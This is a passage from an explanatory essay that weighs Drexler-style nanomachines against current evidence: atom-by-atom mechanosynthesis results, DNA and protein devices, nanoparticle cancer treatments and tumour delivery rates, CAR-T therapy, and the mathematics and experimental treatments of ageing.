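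This was far from an endorsement, but it also differed from Smalley's view that the machines were impossible. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to the narrower goal of cutting patterns into a surface one atom at a time. It calculated that if the smallest features in chip factories kept halving every five years, industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046.

### What laboratories have done

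Researchers first positioned single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope in 1990, dragging xenon atoms across nickel. The xenon was only weakly attached and would have drifted away if the metal had warmed up. Later in the 1990s, Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois used an electric current to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, to which they were strongly bonded. In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. By 2004, Australian researchers had used Lyding's method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal.

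In most of this work, electric current broke the bonds or a gas supplied the new atoms. Researchers had done less with mechanical force alone. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used it to move single atoms vertically in 2003, and in 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues made patterns by exchanging atoms between a tip and a surface.

CBN's papers go further by reporting success rates for several mechanical reactions, some of them used in sequence. The third, by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, covers work on silicon without the hydrogen coat.

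| Operation | Surface | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Add a carbon pair | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Add a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 27 of 32 (84%) |
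| Add a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 (100%) |

The two four-carbon chains take four additions in a row, and multiplying the success rates gives about a 70% chance that all four succeed. The largest pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, while a respirocyte has a billion times as many. At a 93% success rate, the chance of completing a part that takes 1,000 operations is about one in 10^30. Silicon removal succeeded in all 163 attempts, but even that result is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

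These results roughly match what Smalley expected in his last objection. On bare silicon the tool left its carbon pair behind only about half the time. In many of the other attempts it pulled out a silicon atom, and Blue and colleagues could rarely plan more than about five operations in sequence.

The company then changed the conditions, as Drexler had recommended. Coating the chip with hydrogen, except at the two sites where the carbon should go, raised the success rate to 93%. For removing silicon, the chemists replaced the tool's germanium atom with a carbon atom, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and the tool stopped leaving carbon behind. Blue and colleagues attribute this improvement mostly to the new atom, although they also shortened the tool's legs. They also used a tool to pick up a stray silicon atom, a first simple form of error correction.

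So far, a few reactions work reliably in a vacuum, without enzymes or water. They include removing hydrogen or silicon and attaching carbon to silicon or to other carbon. The carbon chains lie on a surface and are at most four atoms long, and nobody at CBN has reported building a block of diamond or a moving part. Each tool molecule adds one carbon pair and is then used up, whereas a factory would have to reload its tools millions of times. The carbon work was done at 4 degrees above absolute zero, though silicon removal also worked at 77.

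The results themselves warrant caution. CBN wants to sell this technology, everyone who wrote Blue and colleagues' paper works or has worked for the company, and it keeps the underlying data private. The researchers identify each product by comparing microscope images with simulations. As a check, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, made the same carbon pairs on silicon by a different method, but they are also at CBN. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous newsletter, noted in June that the carbon results came from one group and had not yet passed peer review, and called independent replication "the open question".

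A commenter on the forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* wrote that Freitas and Merkle's attempt at diamondoid mechanosynthesis had "petered out" because diamond surfaces were hard to work with. The CBN papers show that the two men did not give up on mechanosynthesis. But the published experiments use silicon, so they don't show whether diamond is as hard to work with as the commenter claimed.

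### Building with DNA and proteins

The other route uses soft molecules that fold and stick together by themselves in water. A chemist designs the sequence of a DNA strand or a protein so that its parts attract one another in the right places, then makes trillions of copies at once. This route doesn't require positioning a tool or building a factory out of its own products.

This route has produced far larger structures. Brevix mentions DNA structures about 2 micrometres across, the length of a bacterium, with a mass of 5.4 billion daltons (a dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom). That is roughly half a billion atoms, compared with 18 carbon atoms in CBN's largest pattern. Some of the parts can also move. The National Research Council described a natural rotary motor that researchers had re-engineered so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc started it again. In 2026 David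 Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported new protein cages with controllable curvature, which lets designers build larger containers for genetic medicines. Protein designers do not yet routinely build single machines that recognise a target, change shape and carry out a reaction.

Machines made this way would lack several things that Freitas's designs depend on:

- **High pressure.** A protein shell could not hold oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres, so there would be no respirocyte.
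- **Stiffness.** Long arms and close-fitting gears would bend and shake too much.
- **Fast onboard computing.** DNA can carry out simple logic, but its reactions often take minutes or hours, so it could not replace the respirocyte's computer.
- **Long life.** Enzymes in the body break down unprotected DNA and proteins, often within hours or days, while Freitas expects a respirocyte to last about 20 years.

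The short life of machines made of DNA and protein is also an advantage, because the body can break them down, which it cannot do with diamond. Soft machines can also squeeze through gaps that would stop a rigid one. Most of the abilities they lack hardly matter for finding a tumour cell and releasing a drug, but they matter much more for a robot that would replace chromosomes under the control of a program.

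Jones wrote in Physics World that the quickest way to advanced nanotechnology was to take working parts from cells and reuse them. Drexler saw soft machines as a first stage towards rigid ones, and suggested in his 2003 reply to Smalley that they could give engineers some control over where reactions happen. The National Research Council mentioned small synthetic building blocks that link into rigid shapes as a possible step between the two, but nobody has yet used a soft machine to build a rigid one.

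### What life proves

Drexler's main evidence, that cells already contain molecular machines, is strong but limited. A bacterium can copy itself in about 20 minutes. Cells copy DNA with roughly one mistake per billion letters, because enzymes check the new strand and repair most of the errors. Cells are therefore evidence against the claims that molecular machines can never be accurate enough or can never reproduce themselves.

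Bacteria assemble molecules with soft parts in water, so they are not evidence that a dry diamond machine can do the same, or do it faster. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids to a protein each second, while Drexler wants each tool to perform a million operations a second. Some enzymes reach a million reactions a second, but they repeat a single reaction on small molecules that drift in from the surrounding water, and they don't place each molecule at a new site.

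*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that life uses only a small part of what chemistry allows and leaves out many useful elements, so it would be surprising if nothing better were possible. Jones, by contrast, would be very surprised if engineers could do better than evolution.

Evolution can only make small changes to organisms that already survive, so it has probably missed some good designs, as birds never evolved jet engines. This is a reason to think that some better machine is possible, but it gives us very little reason to believe that a particular design on paper would work. We know that jet engines work because people have built and flown them.

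A medical machine often would not have to outperform living cells. White blood cells leave the bloodstream, recognise infected cells and kill them, so a robot that did only this would need only abilities that biology has shown to be possible. The respirocyte, however, would have to store gas at 1,000 atmospheres, which no living cell does, so the evidence that a machine could do this has to come from experiments with diamond.

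## Small devices already tested against cancer

A tumour a centimetre across contains roughly a billion cells. A treatment that kills 99.9% of them leaves a million, which is too few to show up on most scans. After ten doublings, the tumour is back to its old size.

Doctors can repeat the treatment. If every round killed 99.9% of the remaining cells in a tumour of a billion cells, three rounds would leave one cell on average, and a fourth would leave none about 99.9% of the time. But resistant cells are more likely to survive. If a mutation protects one cell in ten million, 100 cells survive every round, and the tumour that grows back from them is resistant from the start. Oncologists combine drugs for this reason. If one cell in ten million resists the first drug and one in ten million resists a second, unrelated drug, only one in 100 trillion resists both. Some cells also survive by entering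 a tolerant state that may protect them from several drugs at once. *Targeting Polyploid Giant Cancer Cells (PGCCs) to Prevent Cancer Recurrence* discusses one kind, giant cells with extra sets of chromosomes. Treatment with the chemotherapy drug cisplatin can produce these cells.

Surgeons can often cure a cancer that has not spread. A nanorobot would be most useful against cells that have left the original tumour, which may be anywhere in the body, singly or in clumps too small to see. It would have to find nearly all of them without harming the healthy cells around them.

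### DNA containers

*A Logic-Gated Nanorobot for Targeted Transport of Molecular Payloads* (Douglas, Bachelet and Church, 2012) describes the best-known DNA device, a six-sided barrel 45 nanometres long. The Harvard researchers made it by mixing one long strand of virus DNA with 196 short strands, then heating the mixture and cooling it slowly. In this method, called DNA origami, each short strand sticks to chosen stretches of the long one and pulls it into shape.

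A hinge joins the two halves of the barrel at the back, and two locks hold them together at the front. Each lock contains an aptamer, a strand of DNA that binds to one particular protein. If a cell carries that protein, the aptamer binds to it and separates from its partner strand in the lock. When both locks open, the barrel springs open and exposes the antibody fragments inside. With a different aptamer in each lock, the barrel opens only for a cell that has both proteins. Shorter locks opened faster and responded to less protein, but they also opened by accident more often.

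The researchers tested six versions of the barrel on six lines of cultured cancer cells and compared them with barrels that could not open and barrels without locks. The barrels opened for the cells with the matching proteins, and one version stopped leukaemia cells from growing. In a mixture of leukaemia cells and healthy white blood cells, the barrels bound off-target to 0.6% of the cells sampled. That is impressive for a first device, but an adult has about 35 billion white cells in the blood, and 0.6% of those is about 210 million.

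All of this happened in laboratory dishes. Scientific American's *DNA Robot Kills Cancer Cells* (2012) pointed out that the liver quickly clears such containers from the body. Douglas and his colleagues were only beginning to think about tests in mice.

Six years later, another team used a similar design in mice. *A DNA nanorobot functions as a cancer therapeutic* (2018) describes a device that cuts off a tumour's blood supply to starve the cancer cells. *Targeting nucleolin to obstruct vasculature feeding with an intelligent DNA nanorobot* (Li, Liu and Gu, 2018), a commentary on that work, explains the mechanism. A DNA sheet carries about four molecules of thrombin, an enzyme that makes blood clot, and rolls up around them into a tube 90 nanometres long. The strands that fasten the tube contain an aptamer for nucleolin, a protein that is common on the cells lining a tumour's blood vessels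 but scarce on the lining of other vessels. When the aptamer binds to nucleolin, the tube opens and the thrombin starts a clot.

According to ASU News' *Cancer-fighting nanorobots seek and destroy tumors* (2018), the treatment raised the median survival of mice with melanoma from 20.5 to 45 days, and the tumours disappeared completely in three of the eight treated mice. With so few animals, the true rate of complete regression could be from about 9% to 76%. Clots appeared in the tumours within 24 hours, and the researchers found none in the heart, liver, lungs or kidneys. This is encouraging, because a tube that opened in the wrong artery could cause a heart attack or a stroke. The researchers also gave the device to healthy miniature pigs and saw no immune reaction.

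Blocking a tumour's blood vessels is less likely to lead to resistance than attacking the cancer cells, because the cells that line the vessels are not cancerous and mutate less. But the device worked less well on tumours with fewer vessels, and a clump of cancer cells less than about a millimetre across usually has none of its own. Hao Yan, one of the researchers, said that the treatment also prevented the melanoma from spreading in mice. Preventing new spread is valuable, but it is not the same as killing cells that have already settled elsewhere.

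### A switch that responds to acid

Both of these devices need a protein that marks the target. Wang, Baars and colleagues (2024), in *A DNA robotic switch with regulated autonomous display of cytotoxic ligand nanopatterns*, point out that tumours rarely offer an ideal one. Their device, built at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, responds to acidity instead. Solid tumours use up their oxygen and then break down sugar without it, which can lower the surrounding pH from the normal 7.4 to about 6.5, an eightfold rise in hydrogen ion concentration.

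Six protein fragments hang on DNA strands inside a cavity 14 nanometres deep. In acid, each strand winds around the double helix beside it to form a triple helix, which pushes the fragments to the surface in a hexagon 10 nanometres across. There they can bind to death receptors, proteins that make a cell kill itself when several cluster. Almost every human cell has these receptors, so the fragments must stay hidden until the device reaches the tumour.

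In laboratory tests of the switch, fewer than 10% of breast cancer cells were alive after 48 hours at pH 6.5, but at pH 7.4 the device had no effect on them or on three kinds of non-cancerous human cell.

Researchers tested the device in mice with human breast tumours, injecting it either into a vein or directly into the tumour. For each route, four mice received the working device, four received a nearly identical one that could not switch, and two received salt solution. The working device slowed tumour growth by about 30% when injected into a vein and by about 70% when injected into the tumour. Tracking showed that within an hour of injection into a vein, most of the device was in the bladder and none of it had visibly collected in the tumour, which explains the difference.

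The groups were tiny, and the investigators knew which treatment each mouse had received. The mice were also a poor test of safety, because the fragments are designed for human death receptors and may not bind to those on healthy mouse cells. A single stray cancer cell can hardly acidify its surroundings the way a large tumour does, so this switch would probably miss the scattered cells that a cure has to reach.

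### Particles that swim

The DNA devices drift with the blood. *Urease-powered nanobots for radionuclide bladder cancer therapy* (Simó, Serra-Casablancas and colleagues, 2024) describes work in Spain on silica beads that propel themselves. Each bead is about 450 nanometres across and is coated with urease, an enzyme that breaks down the urea in urine. The reaction produces ammonia and carbon dioxide unevenly around the bead, which pushes it along.

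The researchers put the beads into the bladders of mice with bladder cancer and drained the bladders an hour later. About 2.5% of the dose stayed in the tumour, compared with less than 1% for beads without urease or without added urea. The team reported an eightfold overall increase in accumulation. The tumour held about twice as many beads near its surface as it did a tenth of a millimetre further in.

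The beads alone have little effect on a tumour. For treatment, the team loaded them with radioactive iodine. Its radiation travels up to 0.8 millimetres through tissue, so it can kill cells that no bead has reached.

| Treatment | Mice | Final tumour size (size before treatment = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2.45 |
| Beads and urea, no iodine | 13 | 1.93 |
| Low dose of iodine on beads, no added urea | 9 | 1.66 |
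| Low dose of iodine on beads, with urea | 9 | 0.96 |
| High dose of iodine on beads, no added urea | 7 | 0.54 |
| High dose of iodine on beads, with urea | 7 | 0.27 |

The paper's headline reduction of about 90% compares the last row with the first. The tumours in the last row shrank by 73% from their starting size. At the high dose, beads without added urea shrank the tumours by nearly half, so radiation caused much of the shrinkage and swimming increased it. No group received the same iodine without beads, so the experiment can't show how much the beads themselves contributed.

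*Nanomotor-Assisted Intravesical Chemotherapy for Bladder Tumor Reduction* describes a related experiment that replaced the iodine with mitomycin C, a standard drug for bladder cancer. A single dose reduced the volume of mouse tumours by 83%. These reductions are large, but a 90% reduction in a billion-cell tumour would still leave 100 million cells.

The bladder also suits this method unusually well because a doctor can fill it through a catheter, the beads cannot travel far, and the urea in urine fuels them. Blood contains only about a sixtieth as much urea as the solution in these experiments. The evidence for all four designs comes from cells or animals, and no patient trial of any of them appears to have been published by October 2026.

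### Robots that people can steer or program

Machines that a doctor can steer, or that carry a computer, are much larger than these devices.

Fabian Landers, Bradley Nelson and their colleagues at ETH Zurich reported a steerable capsule for delivering drugs in *Science* in November 2025. It is a ball of gelatine up to about 2 millimetres wide. It contains iron oxide, which responds to magnets, and tantalum, which shows up on X-rays. A doctor releases it from a catheter and steers it with magnetic coils outside the body. A rapidly alternating magnetic field then heats the iron oxide until the gelatine dissolves and releases the drug.

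In silicone models of human blood vessels, the capsule delivered its drug to the right place more than 95% of the time. The team also steered it in live pigs and a sheep. They loaded capsules with several drugs, including one for cancer, but the animal tests covered only navigation, not tumour treatment. The capsule could bring a concentrated dose to the artery that feeds a tumour, but it is 250 times too wide for a capillary, so it could not reach individual cells.

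A month later, researchers led by Marc Miskin at the University of Pennsylvania and David Blaauw at the University of Michigan described in *Science Robotics* a robot with its own computer. It measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, roughly the size of a grain of salt. Solar cells power its processor, temperature sensor and electrodes. The electrodes drive ions through the surrounding liquid, and the resulting flow moves the robot. It can follow a program and respond to temperature without wires or outside steering.

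This robot worked in liquid in a laboratory, under a light, and the researchers did not test it in an animal. It uses about 75 nanowatts, some 160 times the power Hogg calculated for a robot 2 micrometres across drifting in the blood, and has about 700,000 times that robot's volume. Engineers would have to shrink its length about a hundredfold and replace the solar cells with a power source that works in the dark to turn it into one of Freitas's machines.

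### How much of a dose arrives

Doctors would inject most of the proposed devices into a vein, because the blood reaches tumours that a needle cannot. In *Analysis of nanoparticle delivery to tumours*, Wilhelm, Tavares and colleagues (2016) surveyed ten years of experiments, covering 117 papers according to U of T Engineering. They found that a median of only 0.7% of the injected particles reached a solid tumour. The liver and spleen remove most of the rest.

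Other measurements are similar. *Gold nanoparticle delivery to solid tumors* found an average of 0.70%, and *From PEGylation to Next-Generation Polymers* cites an analysis of 376 datasets with a median of 0.76%. In that analysis, particles with surface molecules that help them bind to tumours did only slightly better, with a median of 0.89%. This matters for every device with a lock, because the lock can recognise a cancer cell only after the blood has carried the device to it.

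Price, Stern and colleagues (2020), in *A reanalysis of nanoparticle tumor delivery using classical pharmacokinetic metrics*, objected to the measure itself. Pharmacologists usually compare exposures by adding up the concentration in the tumour over time and dividing it by the same figure for the blood. By this method, the tumours' exposure was about 76% of the blood's, according to *Approaches to Improve Macromolecule and Nanoparticle Accumulation in the Tumor Microenvironment*.

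Both figures can be right because tumours are small. A 0.2-gram tumour makes up 1% of a 20-gram mouse, so a drug that spread evenly through the body would leave only 1% of its dose in the tumour. Ordinary chemotherapy does no better. *Extracellular Vesicles as Nanoparticle Delivery Vectors in Cancer Therapy* cites measurements in patients showing that well under 1% of a cisplatin dose reached the tumour, yet cisplatin-based treatment cures most testicular cancers.

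A treatment with a delivery rate of 0.7% therefore doesn't necessarily fail. But tumour exposure lower than blood exposure is a poor result for particles meant to concentrate in the tumour. *Approaches to Improve Macromolecule and Nanoparticle Accumulation* adds that if delivery were as good as the higher figure implies, more treatments that worked in mice should also have worked in patients. *Nanoparticle Platforms in Cancer Immunotherapy* describes both analyses as defensible and the dispute as unsettled.

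Neither figure measures how many cancer cells the devices reach, which is what matters for a cure. *Synthesis, Characterization, and Therapeutic Efficacy of 177Lu-DMSA@SPIONs in Nanobrachytherapy of Solid Tumors* cites an estimate that only 0.0014% of the dose reaches the targeted cancer cells. At that rate, an injection of a trillion devices would deliver 14 million to a billion-cell tumour, or about one for every 70 cells.

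If devices land on cells at random, with an average of m per cell, a fraction e^(−m) of the cells receive none. The average must be about 21 to leave fewer than one cell in a billion without a device, which would take an injection of about 1,500 trillion devices.

A dose of 1,500 trillion DNA devices is surprisingly manageable, because it would weigh only about 13 milligrams. The Karolinska mice received about 6 trillion in each intravenous injection. Wang and colleagues give a price of about $200 a gram for DNA origami made by the cheapest methods, so the DNA would cost a few dollars. The problem with the estimate is that it assumes the devices land at random. Tumours have patchy blood supplies, and cells far from a vessel may receive none however large the dose. Far fewer robots would be needed if they could crawl from cell to cell, which is the best argument for giving them motors and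 computers.

Ouyang, Poon and colleagues (2020), in *The dose threshold for nanoparticle tumour delivery*, found that giving mice more than a trillion particles overwhelmed the liver's immune cells, so more particles got past the liver and up to 12% of the dose reached the tumour. The particles reached 93% of the tumour's cells, which in a billion-cell tumour would leave 70 million unreached. The same liver cells also remove bacteria from the blood, so overwhelming them may be harmful.

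Researchers can avoid the problem by injecting particles directly into the tumour. *Prospects of nanoparticle-based radioenhancement for radiotherapy* describes clinical studies of injected hafnium oxide particles, which strengthen the effect of radiotherapy, and reports better outcomes for patients. But injection works only for tumours that a needle can reach, and surgeons or radiotherapists can already treat many of those.

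### Immune cells that already hunt cancer

The closest thing to a working cancer nanorobot is a T cell, a white blood cell about 7 micrometres across. It crawls through tissue, checks the proteins on the cells it touches, kills the cells whose proteins match its receptor and moves on.

Doctors can change what a patient's T cells recognise. They take T cells from the patient's blood, add a gene for an artificial receptor called a chimeric antigen receptor (CAR), grow the cells in large numbers and return them to the patient. This treatment is called CAR-T therapy. American regulators approved the first one in 2017, for leukaemia in children and young adults. It targets CD19, a protein on the cancerous cells and on healthy B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies.

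In 2018, Shannon Maude and colleagues published the main trial behind that approval. Other treatments had already failed its 75 patients, and 81% went into remission within three months, but the trial had no comparison group. ZUMA-7 provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 359 people with lymphoma to CAR-T cells or standard treatment. After four years, about 55% of the CAR-T group were alive, compared with 46% of the standard-treatment group.

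Unlike any of the devices, T cells can multiply. In 2011, Michael Kalos and colleagues estimated that each CAR-T cell they gave to their first leukaemia patients, together with its descendants, killed at least 1,000 cancer cells. Ten years after treatment, two of those patients still had working CAR-T cells in their blood. A small dose can therefore grow to match a large tumour and remain in the body in case the cancer returns. To do the same, a machine would have to copy itself inside the patient, which Freitas's medical designs do not do.

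T cells still have trouble telling cancer from healthy tissue. The leukaemia treatment also destroys healthy B cells, which patients can survive with infusions of antibodies, but damage to a vital organ can be fatal. In 2010, Richard Morgan and colleagues reported that a woman with colon cancer died five days after an infusion of T cells aimed at the protein HER2. Her lung cells carried small amounts of the protein, and the T cells appear to have attacked them.

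One response is to require two proteins, as Douglas's barrel does. In 2021, Joseph Choe and colleagues engineered T cells that switch on the receptor for one protein after recognising another. The cells cleared human brain tumours in mice. But a cancer can escape such a treatment by losing either protein, and escape is common even with a single target. In Maude's trial, most of the relapses that doctors could test involved leukaemia cells without detectable CD19.

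Solid tumours are even harder to treat, because they release signals that weaken T cells and the cells within one tumour often carry different proteins. In a randomised Chinese trial with 156 patients, published in 2025, the median time before stomach cancer progressed was 3.3 months with CAR-T cells aimed at a protein on the tumours, compared with 1.8 months with standard drugs. This shows the method can work against solid tumours, but it is very far from a cure. T cells can also provoke a dangerous immune reaction, with high fever and low blood pressure, and doctors have no simple way to switch most of them off.

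Growing cells separately for every patient takes weeks and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so several companies are trying to make CAR-T cells inside the body. They inject modified viruses or fatty particles carrying RNA, which deliver the receptor's instructions to T cells. In 2025, doctors in Wuhan reported on the first four patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, to receive one such virus. All four improved and two had complete remissions, but results from four patients with no comparison group can't show how well or how long the treatment works.

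This approach also makes delivery much easier, because the virus or particle only has to reach some of the T cells in the blood, spleen and lymph nodes. With a virus, which adds the gene permanently, those cells can then multiply and find the cancer themselves.

Engineered immune cells already do much of the killing that people want from nanorobots, at least in some blood cancers. They do not repair damaged cells, which Freitas's proposed chromallocyte is meant to do. A diamondoid robot might have other advantages, such as being unaffected by a tumour's chemical signals, stopping on command and checking a dozen proteins before acting. But it would be no better than a T cell at recognising a cancer cell that carried no combination of molecules distinguishing it from healthy cells.

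## What it would take to slow or reverse ageing

If engineered immune cells or robots prevented every death from cancer, average life expectancy would rise by only a few years. The OECD's *Tackling the Impact of Cancer on Health, the Economy and Society* (2024) estimates that life expectancy in the United Kingdom between 2023 and 2050 will be 2.2 years lower than it would be without cancer.

A cure for cancer would add far more years to the lives of the people it saved than to the average life, since an American aged 65 can expect to live about 20 more years. But most people die of something else, and someone who survives cancer at 80 still faces heart disease, stroke and dementia. Medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing to add decades to the average life.

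### The arithmetic of ageing

The mortality hazard is the chance that someone alive at the start of a year will die within it. In adults it doubles about every eight years, a pattern the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. Over 40 years it doubles about five times, which is roughly a 32-fold rise.

Recent American figures fit this well. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the number of people out of 100,000 newborns who would reach each age at 2024 death rates. The hazards below are calculated from those figures and averaged over the five years from each age. The last column shows how long people would live on average if their hazard stopped rising at that age.

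| Age | Hazard per year | Average years left now | Average years left if the hazard stopped rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08% | 60 | 1,200 |
| 45 | 0.32% | 37 | 315 |
| 65 | 1.5% | 20 | 67 |
| 85 | 10% | 7 | 9 |

The doubling explains why curing one disease adds so little. If a cure prevents a fraction f of deaths at every age, each person's risk of dying falls to that of someone 8 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) years younger. The OECD expects cancer to cause 27% of British deaths before the age of 75. Preventing that share of deaths at every age would add about 3.6 years. The OECD's estimate is lower, partly because cancer causes a smaller share of deaths among the very old. Preventing half of all deaths at every age would add eight years, and preventing 90% would add about 27.

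Bostrom gets his 1,400 years by assuming that the risk of death stops doubling with age. He puts the annual risk for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%, and uses 0.07%. If the annual risk stays fixed at h, the chance of being alive after n years is (1 − h)^n. Adding up these chances for every year gives an average life of 1/h, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. His full range gives 1,250 to 2,000 years. The American figure, which includes people in poor health, gives about 1,200.

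Few people would live close to the average. With a constant 0.07% risk of death each year, about 5% of people would die within 73 years, half would die within 990, and 10% would live for more than 3,300.

The calculation assumes that the risk of death never rises, so no part of the body can wear out even over centuries. It also assumes that outside dangers stay as they are now. Most deaths at 20 come from external causes such as accidents, so halving those deaths would add many centuries to the estimate, and a long period of war could remove those centuries. Finally, it assumes that treatment makes old people young again. An 85-year-old who merely stopped ageing would gain about three years.

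### Repair the damage or slow its cause

Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, sorts the damage of ageing into seven kinds. The table has eight rows because it lists mutations and changes in the chemical marks on DNA separately, which he ​groups as one kind.

| Kind of damage | Approach without a robot | What a nanorobot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost cells, such as neurons | Transplant cells grown from stem cells | Little, because the tissue needs new cells |
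| Worn-out cells that stay in the tissue | Kill them with drugs or immune cells | Find and kill them one at a time |
| Mutations in the chromosomes | Treat the cancers, or edit a chosen gene | Replace the chromosomes |
| Changed chemical marks on DNA | Partial reprogramming | Install chromosomes with the right marks |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Put spare copies of the genes in the nucleus | Remove faulty mitochondria |
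| Waste inside cells | Supply enzymes that digest it | Carry the enzymes to the waste |
| Waste between cells, such as amyloid in the brain | Clear it with antibodies | Digest it on the spot |
| Stiff links between long-lived proteins | Cut the links with drugs or enzymes | Cut them one at a time |

Doctors already use cancer treatments and antibodies against amyloid. Most of the other approaches without a robot are still experimental.

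A robot would have its clearest advantage over drugs in correcting mutations, because each cell has its own mutations and a drug does the same thing in every cell. In 2022, Alex Cagan and colleagues found that cells in the lining of the human bowel gain about 47 mutations a year, or more than 3,000 by the age of 70. Freitas's chromosome-replacing robot could in principle correct them all. But mutations may contribute little to ageing apart from cancer, so correcting them may do less to lengthen life than repairing most other kinds of damage. In 2021, Philip Robinson and colleagues studied people with inherited faults in copying DNA, whose cells gain mutations unusually fast. These people had more cancer but did not appear to age early.

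De Grey wants to repair the damage without redesigning the processes that cause it. He argues that metabolism is too complicated to adjust safely, but that there are only a few kinds of damage, and people stay healthy until middle age despite having a good deal of it. If doctors removed enough damage every few decades, a person could stay below the harmful level.

Other researchers would rather change the causes. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) defends the "hyperfunction" theory that ageing comes mainly from growth processes that continue after the body has finished growing. If so, a drug that turns those processes down should delay many diseases together. He says this happens in animals, while human medicine still treats diseases one by one. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair said in an announcement by Life Biosciences (2026), a company he co-founded,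 that ageing comes largely from the loss of information about which genes a cell should use, "not irreversible damage".

These theories lead to different treatments, and which would help more depends on the patient's age. If a drug halved the speed of ageing, so that the risk of death doubled every 16 years, a 45-year-old would gain about 22 years and a 65-year-old about nine. A single repair that gave a 65-year-old the body of a 45-year-old would add about 17 years, even if ageing then continued at its usual speed.

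Alzheimer's disease provides a partial test of repair. In 2022, Christopher van Dyck and colleagues reported a trial of the antibody lecanemab in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. Lecanemab removed much of the amyloid from patients' brains but slowed their decline by only 27% over 18 months. De Grey could fairly answer that it left other damage in place, including dead neurons. But if repair works only when doctors remove most kinds of damage together, his plan will be hard to test one treatment at a time.

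### What treatments have done in animals

Rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems, has some of the strongest evidence for slowing ageing. It blocks mTOR, a protein that promotes growth. In 2009, David Harrison and colleagues reported an experiment at three American laboratories in which mice began eating rapamycin at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in humans. The age by which 90% had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In a later experiment led by Richard Miller, mice started younger and took a higher dose, and median lifespan rose by 26% in females and 23% in males.

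The finding that rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice is unusually reliable because laboratories repeated it in genetically varied mice. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from slower ageing, because many laboratory mice die of cancer and rapamycin slows tumours. Ending cancer in people would add only about two years to life expectancy, so a drug that worked mainly by slowing tumours would help people much less than mice. No trial has shown that rapamycin lengthens human life.

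Senolytics are drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and release inflammatory chemicals. In 2018, Ming Xu and colleagues gave two of them, dasatinib and quercetin, to mice aged 24 to 27 months. The treated mice lived 36% longer from the start of treatment, and their risk of dying at any given time was 65% of that of untreated mice. This added only weeks to their lives, because they were already so old. A drug that reduced people's risk of dying by the same proportion at every age would add about five years to life expectancy.

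Later results have been less encouraging. A large American testing programme found that fisetin, another proposed senolytic, did not lengthen the lives of mice. In a 2020 trial with 183 patients, a senolytic injected into arthritic knees did no better than a placebo. In a 2024 trial, women past the menopause took dasatinib and quercetin for 20 weeks, but the drugs did not reduce bone breakdown, the trial's main measure.

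Partial reprogramming briefly switches on certain genes to return cells to a younger state without changing what type of cell they are. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell into something like an embryonic stem cell. Reprogramming cells this fully in a living body is dangerous. When Spanish researchers switched on all four genes in adult mice in 2013, the animals developed tumours.

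In 2016, Alejandro Ocampo and colleagues switched the genes on for two days a week in mice with a disease that makes them age very fast. Median lifespan rose from about 18 weeks to 24. Researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio later used three of the genes in normal mice 124 weeks old, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. The company correctly called this a 109% increase in remaining life, but total lifespan rose by only about 7%.

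Sinclair's laboratory is also testing SL-100, a mixture of drugs meant to reprogram cells throughout the body. Griffin (2026) reports in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, a doctor's newsletter, that the mixture raised the average lifespan of fast-ageing mice by 25%. A journalist who saw the data noted that the increase in median lifespan, 15.4%, was not statistically significant. Sinclair's team has not published the results or the ingredients. Another Harvard group gave mice a similar mixture and found that it either did nothing or was toxic, depending on the dose.

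Lifespan may be easier to extend in short-lived animals than in people. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, mentions that silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. No treatment has come close to that in normal mice.

### The first human trial of reprogramming

Life Biosciences treated the first patient with ER-100 in June 2026. The treatment is for glaucoma and NAION (a sudden loss of blood supply), two diseases that damage the optic nerve. According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, the company expects to treat about 18 people. It chose the eye partly because any harm should stay there.

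A doctor injects a disabled virus carrying three of Yamanaka's genes into the eye. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. The patient takes it daily for eight weeks and then stops, which limits the risk that cells will lose their specialised identity or become cancerous.

In October Life Biosciences reported on three people with glaucoma who had received the lowest dose. After 56 days none had had a serious side effect, and the trial's safety board allowed the company to triple the dose. In two of the three, at least 28% of the points in a standard vision test had improved by more than 4 decibels, so the patient could see a light about 2.5 times dimmer there than before.

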